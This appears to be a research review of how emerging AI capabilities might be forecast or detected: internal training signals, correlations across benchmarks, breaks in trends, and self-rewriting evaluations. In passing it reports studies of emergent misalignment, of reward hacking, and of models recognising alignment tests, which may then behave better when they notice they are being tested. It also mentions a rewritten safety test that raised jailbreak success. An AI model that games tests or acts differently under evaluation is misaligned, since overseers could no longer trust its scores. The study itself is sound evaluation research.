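*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for an advance warning. It tested whether the copy head can be used to predict the induction head, by training 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with settings that differed only in random seed. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, the models became able to continue repeated sequences. The copy head passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which the models passed it almost exactly matched the order in which they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). The best possible threshold on the ordinary loss ranked the models equally well, but gave only 50 steps' warning, when the change was already under way.

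Howe's forecast for each run is a range 300 steps wide. Someone who had seen the earlier runs could have guessed step 6,525 every time and never been wrong by more than 875 steps. Using the copy head reduces the likely error to about 150 steps, a smaller improvement than the correlation suggests.

The blind tests are more convincing. Howe fixed the rule in advance and applied it once to new models. One group had a wider network and less repetition in its text, and the other had a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the forecast range in all 10 runs in the first group and 9 of 10 in the second.

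To check for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not gain the ability, because their text contained no repetition or their network had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then trained models on a language designed to make looking at the previous token useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all 10 that could not gain the ability. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's output, gave no false alarms and a median of 1,900 steps' notice.

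The delay between the alarm and the ability depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change, made the delay about 2.3 times as long, as did halving the number of examples per step. Howe found that a ratio worked better than a fixed delay. Across 80 runs, the ability typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step number of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,000 implies that the ability will appear near step 5,950. This rule passed a blind test on five new runs.

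Howe's experiments on grokking, with 466 runs, are less encouraging. A forecaster that combined several internal signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on runs like those it had learned from, but it failed when Howe changed the training method. A simpler signal still worked after the change, but it was more prone to false alarms. This is a serious problem for Wang's purpose, because a new training method is one of the more likely causes of a change in kind, and a monitor that developers tuned on their old methods may fail when they introduce a new one.

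Another of Howe's measures, a spectral one that needed no labelled examples, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice. It then failed a test Howe had specified in advance, partly because it had mostly been responding to the changes to the training method, not to the ability that was about to appear. The spectral entropy result needs the same kind of test before anyone relies on it.

Howe also examined saved copies of public language models, including Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters and two generations of OLMo, a family from the research institute Ai2. In all seven sets, the copy head formed before the ability appeared. In OLMo 2, for example, it was present after a billion tokens, when the ability was still absent. But these models had finished training long before, so the check was retrospective. Each set also contained only one run per configuration, so Howe could not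 test forecasts for individual runs.

### A measure that does not need a known mechanism

Using Howe's alarm requires knowing which ability is coming and which part of the network precedes it. The local learning coefficient requires neither. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

The coefficient describes how many ways there are to change a model's parameters without making its loss much worse. If a model has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², the settings with a loss below a small number ε form a disc of area πε. If the loss is only x², y makes no difference, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 and the strip's by a factor of 10. The coefficient is the power of ε, which is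 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A lower coefficient means more of the possible changes leave the loss almost unaffected.

Researchers can't calculate this directly for a real network, so they estimate it by making many small random changes to the parameters and recording how much the loss rises on average. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracks the estimate throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The estimate rose and fell, with short plateaus in between, and the paper uses these plateaus to divide training into five stages.

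Most of the stages matched changes identifiable by other means. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases. Copy heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries without specifying any of these structures, so the coefficient is the closest of these measures to what Wang is asking for. It can show that a network is reorganising even when nobody has thought of a test for the result. But they needed separate measurements to find out what each stage consisted of. They also drew the boundaries on the complete curve after training, and a plateau is little help in predicting what will follow it.

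### Has any measure predicted a change in a large model?

No measure of this kind has predicted a transition in a large language model before anyone observed it. In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective, and add that nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition. Researchers usually study a finished model, work out which internal structure mattered, and then look for it in earlier saved copies. Howe predicted a transition in blind tests, but in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages.

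Findings about grokking may not carry over well to large models. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on fewer than 4,000 examples, repeated thousands of times, whereas developers train a language model on a vast amount of text, most of it seen only a few times. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking apply to pretraining on that scale.

Some forecasts of narrower changes come closer to practical use. In one study described in the survey, researchers trained small models further on a task and measured how much sooner the ability appeared. This let them predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Like the forecasts from test scores, this method needs a named task.

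In emergent misalignment, a model trained further on a narrow harmful task starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Barez and colleagues report that internal features associated with particular personas can predict whether this will happen. They also describe a predictor of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what people want. The predictor uses signals from training, such as how varied the model's answers are. Given one case that leads to reward hacking and one that does not, it would rank them correctly about 82% of the time. Each method predicts a problem that researchers had already identified.

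Testing an alarm on a large model would be expensive. Howe could measure false alarms by training dozens of small models, some of which could never gain the ability. A developer that trains one model of a given size has no such comparison, and it wouldn't know how to build one for an ability nobody has described. It could still try a general measure such as the local learning coefficient and treat an unexplained change as a reason to pause and run more tests. Such an alarm would be useful even if it didn't identify what had changed, provided it didn't go off too often, but nobody has established how often it would go off during the training of a large model.

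## Can a set of tests show that it is going out of date?

Wang's second remedy is for testers to watch for meta-signals, which are patterns across many test results. This doesn't require looking inside a network. He names four meta-signals: the distribution of scores, the correlations between tests, abilities the tests don't measure, and breaks in previously smooth trends.

### How successes are spread over a test

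An average score doesn't show which tasks a model completed. If every earlier model passed the easy tasks and failed the hard ones, and a new model with the same average often does the reverse, the new model probably works differently. To notice this, a tester needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models.

METR rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a task's length to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore leaves out a lot of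 what makes a task hard for a model, and a tester would have to know this normal pattern of successes and failures well before calling a new pattern strange.

The scale can also produce jumps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, would take a much larger improvement.

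The spread of successes is more useful for showing that a test has become too easy. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true change could have been anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of 13. METR's test had few very long tasks and the model passed most of them, so there was little evidence of the task length at which its success rate fell to 50%. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

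That warning worked, and it came from the test results themselves. But it detected saturation, the kind of failure that people were already noticing without meta-signals.

### Counting the ways in which models differ

Correlations between test scores could reveal a change that no single test shows. If models that are good at mathematics have always been good at programming too, and a new generation breaks that pattern, the tests may be picking up a new difference between models.

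The standard tool for this is principal component analysis. Suppose a developer has scores for many models on five tests and rescales each test so that its variance, a measure of how much the models differ on it, is 1. The total variance is then 5. The first principal component is the weighted combination of the five scores on which the models differ most, and its eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for. The second component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. The process continues until there are five components, whose eigenvalues add up to 5.

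For two tests with a positive correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. At r = 0.9 they are 1.9 and 0.1, so 95% of the variation lies along the sum of the two scores and 5% along the difference.

The participation ratio turns a list of eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions:

effective dimensions = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

The ratio is 1 if one component accounts for everything and 5 if all five are equal. Two cases in between are more realistic.

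| Eigenvalues | Share of the first component | Sum of squares | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 90% | 20.32 | 1.2 |
| 3.0, 1.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 60% | 11.62 | 2.2 |

In the first pattern, a model's overall strength predicts nearly all its scores. A developer who saw that pattern last year and the second this year would have reason to think that models now differ in a second way. To identify that difference, the developer would look at which tests have large weights in the second component.

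Published results are closer to the first case. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which the first component accounted for about 80% of the variation. That implies about 1.5 effective dimensions, no matter how the other 20% is divided. Amin also compared 34 leading models from 2024 to 2026 on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and the science test GPQA. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.72, which implies about 1.3 effective dimensions out of a possible 2.

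Testers have seen the measures in a set diverge at least once. When Epoch AI examined whether AI progress had sped up, it found that three of its four metrics accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, continued on its earlier linear trend. That benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions. If so, the divergence was a sign of a real change in how developers trained models and a clue to what that change had improved. But it became visible only after many of the new models had been released.

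Such delays are hard to avoid, because estimating a correlation takes many models. If eight models give a correlation of 0.7, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.94. With Amin's 34 models, it still runs from about 0.50 to 0.85. The first model of a new kind would be one point among many, so it would barely change the correlation. A tester would do better to measure how far that model lies from the pattern of the others.

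Saturation can also look like a new dimension. If two tests measure exactly the same ability, each with random noise of 2 points, and differences in ability spread the models' scores by a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between the tests is 0.96. Once the models crowd near the top and that spread shrinks to 2 points, noise makes up half of the variation and the correlation drops to 0.5. The effective number of dimensions then rises from about 1.0 to 1.6, even though the models have gained no new ability.

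### A correlation that changed sign

Amin's main study is the most direct attempt to find a change of regime in the correlations. It covers 63 base models (models without post-training) from 16 families. It measures reasoning with HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

For each pair of neighbouring model sizes in a family, Amin divided the change in the TruthfulQA score by the change in the HellaSwag score. A negative ratio means the larger model reasoned better but was less truthful. In most families the ratio was negative among small models and positive among large ones. It changed sign at 0.12 billion parameters in one family and at 7 billion in another. In families trained on carefully selected data, the ratio was never negative.

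The strongest figure comes from Pythia, a series of eight research models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, where the correlation between the two tests was −0.989. Across large models from several other families, it was above +0.78. The loss of the Pythia models followed a smooth power law almost perfectly, so a developer who tracked only the loss would have had no reason to suspect that truthfulness was getting worse.

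That is roughly what Wang hopes a meta-signal can do, but the correlation of −0.989 is weaker evidence than it looks. The eight models are different sizes of one design, so they are not independent observations. If one score rises steadily with size and the other falls steadily, their correlation will be close to −1 whatever the reason. Amin puts the turning point at 3.5 billion parameters, but the correlation also includes the two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion. A nearly perfect negative correlation across the whole series is hard to reconcile with a reversal near the top of it. Amin's 95% interval for the turning point extends to 13.4 billion parameters, beyond the largest model.

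The result may also reflect the design of TruthfulQA more than the behavior of models. In small models, scores for reasoning, common sense and knowledge all moved in the opposite direction to truthfulness, but those three moved together at nearly every size. Amin acknowledges that earlier researchers had found that TruthfulQA scores fall and then rise as models grow. One plausible reason is that very small models haven't yet learned the misconceptions that the questions invite. Both tests are old, and a sign change on this pair needn't mean that honesty in general works differently in large models.

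Amin argues that the conflict arises because narrow networks can't express both abilities in their output. Part of the evidence comes from dividing every score by the network's width, which changed the Pythia correlation from −0.989 to +0.963. But width grows with size, so the division can create a positive correlation by itself. If one score stays at 50 and another stays at 30, dividing both by widths of 1, 2 and 4 gives 50, 25 and 12.5 for the first and 30, 15 and 7.5 for the second, which are perfectly correlated. Amin admits that this can happen and offers other evidence for the explanation, including an experiment in which a wider output layer made the two abilities agree more. The problem doesn't affect the sign change in the unadjusted scores.

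Another claimed confirmation comes from OLMo. From its 1-billion-parameter model to its 7-billion-parameter model, the HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points while the TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1%, so the ratio was zero. Amin treats this as an independent test of where the boundary lies, but used OLMo's scores to set it.

The effective number of dimensions, measured by the participation ratio, fell as models grew, from 1.38 in the negative phase to 1.22 in the positive phase and 1.15 for the most advanced models. The last figure is based on only three models. Amin also used unscaled scores, which gives more weight to tests on which models' scores vary more. For example, two unrelated tests with standard deviations of 15 and 3 points have a participation ratio of only 1.08, even though they measure two separate things.

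The participation ratio would not have revealed the sign change either. For two rescaled tests it equals 2/(1 + r²), where r is their correlation, so it is the same for −0.9 as for +0.9. A developer who wants to use correlations as a warning has to look at the correlations themselves as well as any summary of them.

### When a smooth trend breaks

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 and proposes loss as a measure that all developers could share. OpenAI measured each model on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical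 probability that a model gives to the correct next token therefore grew by about 2% a year before that date and 17% a year after it.

Other ways of fitting the trend put the increase at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's later work. The break is large under all of them, but a tester can't learn from it what the new models can do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis".

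The break may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. The model it produced around March 2026 combined two years of research, and larger ones followed quickly. On this account, the break came when OpenAI caught up on delayed work. gw treats this as the default explanation, and it fits the timing. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that the change was less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

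METR found no break matching the loss break in its own capability index or in Epoch AI's, each of which combines many tests into one number. One would expect to see a break there if the loss break marked a new regime of ability. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as written reasoning, and that progress in this skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes.

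The arrival of reasoning models gave the opposite result. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning model appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In late 2025, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was still close to GPT-4's in 2023. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. At 6 points a year, that 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years.

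| Change | OpenAI's pretraining loss | Epoch AI's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, from September 2024 | Little overall change by late 2025 | Growth rose from 6 to 14 points a year |
| New pretraining gains, from February 2026 | Fell about seven times faster | No matching break |

OpenAI measures the loss before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect anything a model learns at that stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point about using loss to set limits on development at the company. A tester who relied on loss for warnings would have received none during the largest recent change in how models work, but would have received one in 2026, when the capability indices were following their usual course.

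The break in Epoch AI's index is better evidence of a change in kind, but its timing differed between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist separated the index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, and found that scores for OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both breaks came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If that is right, a tester who combined the companies' results would have dated the change at Anthropic more than a year too early.

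### The trend in task length

The growth of METR's time horizons, the best-known trend in AI capability, has also sped up. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which means it grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that after METR revised the measurements in early 2026, models released in 2025 gave a doubling time of about three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before METR's update of 20 November 2026 and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

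The rate of growth is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not change the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one source of bias, that METR may have hired stronger people to attempt the harder tasks.

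If the horizon starts doubling faster, testers can expect their tasks to run out sooner. But the faster doubling doesn't show whether models have gained a new kind of ability, because the horizon measures every success in human hours. METR's November update added open-ended tasks as well as longer ones. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The horizon could keep growing at the old rate whether models stayed weak at such work or suddenly became good at it.

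### Breaks that come from the measurement

Some breaks come from a change in measurement rather than in the models. OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase relays a concern that the published loss figures may not correct for this. If a line of code has a total loss of 5, its loss per token is 0.5 when the line is cut into ten tokens and 0.625 when it is cut into eight. The model that uses eight tokens looks worse, although it predicts the whole line equally well. An uncorrected change would hide progress at the time of GPT-4o and make the later fall in loss look steeper. The sample of code was also small, as OpenAI admits.

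New tools and prompts can raise scores in the same way. A tester can separate their effect by running old models under the new conditions. For example, an old model might score 60% with the old tools, and a new model 75% with new ones. If the old model scores 70% with the new tools, the tools account for 10 of the 15 points. Rerunning old models costs money, and it becomes impossible once a company withdraws them.

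Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range of lengths that then mattered most, so passing one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning tasks, which developers already had commercial reasons to train for. A developer could therefore produce an apparent break without seeing METR's questions. The model would have improved at such tasks, but that would be little evidence that it had improved at other work. New tasks of the same type wouldn't reveal this, so a tester would need tasks of a different type that take people about as long.

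Loss has a similar weakness when it is used to set limits, since a developer might then want its model to look weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, because ordinary text contains Z, so its loss would understate its abilities.

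### Abilities that none of the tests touch

Signals calculated from test scores can't detect anything about a model that doesn't affect those scores. Suppose each of five test scores is a weighted sum of a model's abilities plus some noise. If a new ability has a weight of zero in all five, the scores will be the same whether the model has a great deal of it or none, and so will every average, correlation and eigenvalue calculated from them. Wang gives the example of a model that leaves out facts. If this habit changed none of the model's scores on tests of mathematics, programming and factual accuracy, it wouldn't change the correlations between those tests either.

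An ability that affects some scores slightly could still be detectable, and recognising a test is a good candidate. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which AI agents explored 19 evaluations of alignment, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two types apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like bait. If a model behaves better when it notices such clues, its scores on realistic and artificial versions of the same test should diverge. A tester could watch for that gap, but only after thinking of the problem and building both versions.

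Abilities outside the tests are therefore the only item on Wang's list that can't be calculated from existing results. They require other information, such as comparisons with real work. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because they depend on converting one benchmark scale into another, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

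In both comparisons, models were less useful than their scores implied. Neither comparison revealed an ability that the tests had missed.

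## How do tests that rewrite themselves work?

By 2024, two years before Wang's essay, researchers had published working versions of his third remedy, the self-evolving eval. Later systems choose harder questions, rewrite the programs that generate questions, or change what a judge model scores.

### Altering old questions

Siyuan Wang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Self-Evolving*, used GPT-4 to turn existing questions into new ones. One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. GPT-4 can alter this in six ways:

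- ask something else about the same facts
- ask something harder, such as how many days she needs to save $100 (six)
- reword the facts
- add irrelevant facts, such as how much milk her cows give
- change the numbers, and with them the answer
- ask about one part of the solution, such as the steps it requires

GPT-4 also checked the questions and answers. It first solved the original questions, and the system dropped any it got wrong. After writing a new question and answer, GPT-4 had to confirm that the answer was right and reject a wrong answer to the same question. Of 100 GSM8K questions, 96 passed the first check, and these yielded 90 acceptable rewordings but only 55 acceptable harder questions.

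On the GSM8K variants with different or harder questions, ChatGPT's score fell from 93% to 61%. GPT-4's score fell from 100% to 85%, although it had written those questions and approved the answers. Either GPT-4 was inconsistent or some of the approved answers were wrong. In either case, a test built this way can't be much harder than the problems the model that writes it can reliably solve.

### Keeping the questions that several models fail

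A question written to be hard for one model may be easy for others. *ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, October 2025) is designed to avoid this by choosing questions that several models get wrong. It handles each benchmark question as follows.

1. GPT-4o describes the skill that the question tests, such as arithmetic with several steps.
2. It writes five new questions, with answers, that should test the same skill in a harder form.
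3. Acting as the judge, it discards any question that has a wrong answer or tests something else.
4. Three models, drawn from a pool of six, attempt the remaining questions. The system keeps the three questions on which they do worst on average.
5. GPT-4o reads those three as examples and writes five more. After three rounds, the hardest surviving question replaces the original.

The pool consisted of small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Their scores on GSM8K fell sharply.

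| Model | Original GSM8K | Rewritten GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.1% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.8% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 78.3% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1% | 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 52.2% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.4% | 12.9% |

Faulty questions explain little of this. Three experts checked 100 of the new questions and judged that 96 were correct and 95 tested the same skill as the originals. One faulty question left out a time limit that the solver needed. A similar rewrite of a safety test raised the share of harmful prompts that worked on Qwen3-4B from 5.2% to 24.2%.

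Liu and colleagues also state in their abstract that the method separates models better, but their results don't support this. They measure separation by how far the models' scores lie from the average. On GSM8K this distance fell from 15.2 to 12.2 points, and it fell on the other two benchmarks too. Their "fairness" measure, which is highest when all models fail equally often, did improve. By their definitions, fairness and separation always add up to 100%, so no rewrite could have improved both.

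The system had also used these six models to choose the questions. It kept a question because some of them had failed it, so a model from outside the pool would probably score higher on the new test than these results suggest.

### Rewriting the program that writes the test

In *MetaBench-Harness* (September 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite the program that generates the questions, and they tested the results on models that had played no part in the process.

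The system has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent creates variations on existing problems and writes a checking program for each new task. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 then attempt the tasks. Based on the results, the agent develops each line of tasks further, leaves it alone or starts again from a different problem. In the outer loop, Claude Sonnet 5 reads the full record of earlier rounds and proposes changes to the program that generates the tasks, and a judge model picks the best proposal. The system is designed to produce tasks on which the two test models have a low average score and a large gap between their scores.

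Chen and colleagues started from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, and ran five rounds. The average score of DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model, fell from 90% on the original problems to 32% on the new ones, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 83% to 14%. When they kept the generating program fixed, DeepSeek scored 82%. When they asked for new problems without trying them out on any model, DeepSeek scored 100%, so a model that tries to write harder problems without such feedback can make a test easier.

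The second experiment began with 165 programming-contest problems. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4's score dropped from 58.6% to 29.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5's barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.9%. The system succeeded in widening the gap between them from 25 points to 55, but it did not make the test harder for every model.

There are two reasons to be careful with the mathematics scores. First, Chen and colleagues limited each answer to 32,000 tokens. Another Chinese model, Kimi-K2.5, used 28,982 on average on the new problems, about twice as many as before, so some of its failures probably came from reaching the limit. Second, some of the new tasks had faults. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether each task was valid, measured the intended skill and had a reliable checker. Of the final tasks, 70% met all three criteria, compared with an average of 49% over all the mathematics rounds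 and 44% over all the programming rounds. On a sample of tasks, people agreed with the model's overall verdict 80% of the time.

### Changing what the judge scores

In May 2026, the same month as Wang's essay, Huang, Liu and colleagues described a system that can add new scoring dimensions as well as new scenarios, in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* It tests emotional support, where conversations have no correct answer. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, including advice restraint (knowing when not to give advice).

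The researchers wrote nine dimensions by hand and then removed two that largely duplicated others. In each generation after that, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed three changes, which could add a dimension, remove one or add a training scenario. The system accepted the best change only if it raised the test's fitness:

fitness = discrimination × reliability × transfer × independence

A test's fitness is the product of four factors, each between 0 and 1: how well the test separates models, how stable its scores are when repeated, how well it works on a kind of conversation kept out of the process, and how little its dimensions overlap. Multiplying the factors makes it harder to raise the fitness by improving one at the expense of another. If all four are 0.5, the fitness is 0.0625. Raising one to 1 and cutting another to 0 leaves the average at 0.5 but reduces the fitness to 0.

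Over 11 generations the system accepted seven changes and went from seven dimensions to 11. It stopped after four generations in a row without improvement.

Huang, Liu and colleagues also scored 49 models. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points, while the average over all nine original dimensions fell by 0.32, so the average alone would have shown little of the change. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its score by 3.46 points, so the model could still hold back but didn't by default.

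This is a good example of an overall score hiding a decline in behaviour. But it is weak evidence for self-evolving tests, because people wrote the advice-restraint dimension. The main run of 49 models used the seven hand-written dimensions, not the 11 that the system ended up with. When the researchers later rescored the same conversations with all 11, they found the same decline.

Developers also can't easily tell how far to trust the judge. On a separate set of human conversations, the rank correlation between the judges' scores and people's own ratings was only about 0.40. Scores from judges in different model families differed about 15 times as much as one judge's scores differed between two runs. Getting the same result twice from the same judge is therefore weak evidence that the result is right.

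### Where the right answers come from

In a reply to Wang, Xuan (Billy) Zhang pointed out that a self-evolving eval has to both generate harder tasks and verify their answers. These requirements conflict, because if a model can reliably answer every question it writes, the questions aren't hard for it, and if it can't, the correct answers have to come from somewhere else.

One possible source is a vote. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used voting in a training method with no human-written questions or answers. They start with two copies of a model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, a substitute for a verified answer. If p is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, then, apart from a penalty for repetitive questions,

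Challenger's reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

The Challenger's reward is 1 when half of the Solver's answers agree and 0.2 when nine out of ten do, so the Challenger learns to write questions that the Solver answers inconsistently. The Solver then trains on the questions where three to seven of its ten answers agreed.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 42. The Solver answers 42 four times, 40 five times and 38 once. The pseudo-label is the most common answer, 40, so training rewards the five answers of 40 and discourages the four correct ones. More votes won't help if the Solver is more likely to answer 40 than 42.

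Huang, Yu and colleagues checked 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The pseudo-labels matched those answers 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Over those rounds, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Solver rose from 42.6 to 49.1, but it fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. The researchers call bad labels a potential bottleneck but did not prove that they caused the decline. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that Huang acknowledged that the problem is fundamental to self-evolving systems.

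Bad labels would do even more obvious damage in a test. If someone used the third-round questions and labels as a benchmark, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 63%, and a model that made the same mistakes as the Solver could easily score higher.

In *Agent0*, Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave both copies a tool for running code. One copy earned extra reward for writing tasks that led the other to use the tool. Over three rounds, the average number of tool calls per task rose from 1.65 to 2.60. The first-round solver's pass rate fell from 64% on the first set of tasks to 51% on the third, so the tasks were apparently getting harder.

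Agent0 still takes its labels from a majority vote. Running code prevents arithmetic mistakes, but a program can correctly calculate the answer to a misread question. Xia and colleagues recognised that the labels would contain errors, so they gave less weight to questions on which the answers differed. They also loosened the limits on how far training could change the model on those questions. Together, these two changes accounted for two points of the final mathematics average of 58.2. They report steady improvement over three rounds, but the 4-billion-parameter model in R-Zero also improved for three rounds before getting worse in the fourth, so a longer run would be a better test.

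Some other systems replace the vote with something more reliable. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model sets itself programming tasks, and its answers are checked by running the code. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) extends this approach to tasks written in ordinary language, where a program alone checks the answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human-written examples to keep the generated questions from drifting.

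Building a task backwards from its answer also helps. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and then ask a model to find them from the product, which can be very difficult. Chen and colleagues' system used the same principle when it planted a fault in a program and prompted a model for an input that would expose it. Both conditions in Zhang's reply can therefore hold at once, at least where a program can check whether an answer is right. A program can't do that in Wang's example of an assistant that leaves out facts.

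### Comparing scores from different versions

Even with perfect answers, a changing test makes it hard to measure progress, because this year's score and last year's refer to different questions. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes the problem exactly. It places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question on one scale. In the simplest version,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

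Suppose a developer replaces a test with a harder one just as a better model arrives.

| | Old questions (difficulty 0) | New questions (difficulty 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (ability 1) | 73% | 50% |
| New model (ability 2) | 88% | 73% |

If the old model takes only the old test and the new model takes only the new one, both score 73%, and the scores don't show the progress.

The usual remedy is to keep some questions, called anchor items, in both versions. If the old model got 73% of the anchors right and the new one gets 88%, the developer can convert both scores to abilities by taking the natural logarithm of the odds. The old model's ability is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and the new model's is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so the new model is one unit more able. If it scores 73% on the new questions, they must be one unit harder than the old ones.

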